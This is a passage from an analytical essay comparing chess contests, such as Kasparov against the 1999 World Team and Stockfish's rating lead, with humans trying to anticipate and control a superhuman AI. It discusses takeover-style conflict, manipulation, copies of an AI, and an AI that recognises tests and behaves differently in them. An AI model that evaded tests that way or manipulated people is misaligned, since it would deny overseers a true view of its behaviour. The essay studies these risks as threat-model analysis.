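The last three rows are only rough, because engine and human ratings aren't on the same scale. A rating predicts results against other players in the same pool, and the engines in these lists play only each other. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave the predictions within a list unchanged. Stockfish 18's two ratings differ by 264 points for the same reason, and Banks advises readers to consult other lists as well. The conditions also differ, since Stockfish 17.1's rating comes from games with about two minutes plus a second a move, while Carlsen's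 comes from slow tournament play.

Even if the rating scales are off by several hundred points, the gap is much larger than in 1999. The commenter Steven's guess implied that a partner and a day per move were worth about 350 rating points, which would have put either Svidler or Bacrot ahead of Kasparov. With the same help but no engine, Carlsen would still expect to score only about 25 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish 17.1.

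The gap may also grow while a team prepares. Mind Matters (2021) quotes a Quanta Magazine report that a later program, AlphaGo Zero, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Carlsen's rating, by contrast, is 47 points lower than Kasparov's was in July 1999.

No rating system like the one in chess measures skill at running a company or persuading a government, so we can't assume that an AI's lead in those areas would be as large as Stockfish's.

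### What changes outside chess

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters, calls games "a very, very unusual thing." A reader called norswap, commenting on avturchin's post about the end of the centaur era, similarly argued that we can learn little about other human activities from games with limited options and full information. Branwen replied that Kasparov and Cowen had generalised from chess while it suited them. The objection to generalising from games applies equally to pessimists who cite Stockfish and optimists who cite the World Team.

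Chess has fixed rules. Kasparov could surprise the World Team by moving his king to the corner, but he couldn't invent a new way for a king to move. An AI that discovers an unknown software flaw or a new technology has done something close to that. Such an AI is harder to anticipate because people can't prepare a reply to a kind of action they have never imagined. But people can also change the rules for an AI, which the World Team couldn't do to Kasparov. For example, a developer can cut off an AI's internet access. This may help people control the outcome even when they have no idea what the AI would have done.

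In chess, both sides can also see the whole board. Hidden information makes an opponent harder to predict, and Libratus beat people at a game with hidden cards. Secrecy could still help the weaker side, as it might have in 1999 if Kasparov hadn't been able to read the forum. People may also be able to learn much more about an AI than a chess player can about an opponent, because they can copy it and test it thousands of times, as the researchers did with KataGo. That would make the AI easier to anticipate than a chess opponent, unless it recognised the tests and behaved differently in them.

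Chess positions have about 30 legal moves, few enough for a team to list. Most real situations have no such list, so naming the exact action in advance is almost impossible, though it may still be possible to prepare for it. Tiny differences matter in chess, where a king on h1 instead of g2 ruined several days of preparation. Outside chess, one defence often covers many variations. For example, a backup protects a company's files whether a thief, a fire or an AI destroys the originals.

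Chess players can try out a line on a board and then put the pieces back. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero learned this way and that the real world doesn't allow it. People therefore can't rehearse their replies, which makes anticipation harder, and a team member who correctly spots a danger can't prove it to the others.

The AI can't rehearse in the real world either, but it may have less need to. Tessa mentions AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins that scientists once had to determine with X-rays. She also cites a model that designed bacteria-infecting viruses, some of which worked on the first attempt. Both programs learned from large amounts of data, which an AI planning something unprecedented would lack.

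Manipulation is harder to judge. *davidmanheim's shortform* asks whether a superintelligence could play "social 12-D chess" and steer people towards any outcome it wanted, even though no feasible search could predict their reactions exactly. Barak and Edelman are sceptical because a human's greater intelligence does little to help persuade a dog to give up a bone. But people do get bones away from dogs, usually by offering them something better.

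A sound defence is enough to draw at chess. The World Team failed to foresee 35.Kh1 and still had a drawn endgame 15 moves later. In a conflict with an AI, nobody knows whether humans would start from a position they could defend, and there is no equivalent of the chess rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. These differences make a failed prediction more harmful, though they don't make the AI harder to predict.

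People would, however, start with most of the world's resources, which is a large handicap for an AI. Playing without an engine, Nakamura scored half a point in two games against Stockfish when it started a pawn down. An AI and people might also both gain from trade, which chess players can't do. Yudkowsky's Tessa doubts that trade would protect anyone. In her view, a modern country that came across a land of hunter-gatherers could get richer faster by taking the land than by trading, and would hold back only if it cared about the hunter-gatherers.

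The last difference is that chess players know their opponent's goal, whereas people may be mistaken about an AI's. A club player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but expects to be checkmated, because he knows the grandmaster wants to win. People who are mistaken about an AI's goal couldn't predict its moves or where they lead.

### Numbers, time and tools on the other side

The stronger side can also use teams, time and tools. If a company ran 10,000 copies of an AI for 100 hours, they would do a million hours of work, or more than a century without a break. The World Team's ten busiest analysts may have put in about 1,500 hours by early September 1999.

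Such numbers would help most with tasks like proving a theorem, where a computer can check every attempt and one success is enough. Yudkowsky credits the economist Robin Hanson with the useful habit of asking, for every obstacle people face, why AIs wouldn't face it too. Crowds of AIs would also struggle to pick the best idea when no computer can check it, and copies of one AI would share its blind spots. But the copies could largely escape the two problems Yudkowsky saw in the World Team. Every copy starts with the full skill of the original, and Tessa imagines a superintelligence dividing into a thousand instances that share their memories and insights.

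Long thinking times may not favour people either. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues from the slowness of nerve cells that a mind could physically run at least a million times faster than a human brain. A rule giving each side a day per move would then give the AI the equivalent of about 2,700 years of human thinking. This is an estimate of what physics allows, and no existing system is guaranteed to be that fast. But even a much smaller speed advantage would let the AI do more thinking each day than its opponents.

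Barak and Edelman accept that a long-term AI might have short-term tools of its own. Equal tools seem to have helped Topalov against Kasparov, but the players' engines did only part of the analysis. With a superhuman AI, the tools would do nearly all the analysis on both sides. The contest would then be mainly between two AIs, and people would depend on their AI being strong enough and actually working for them.
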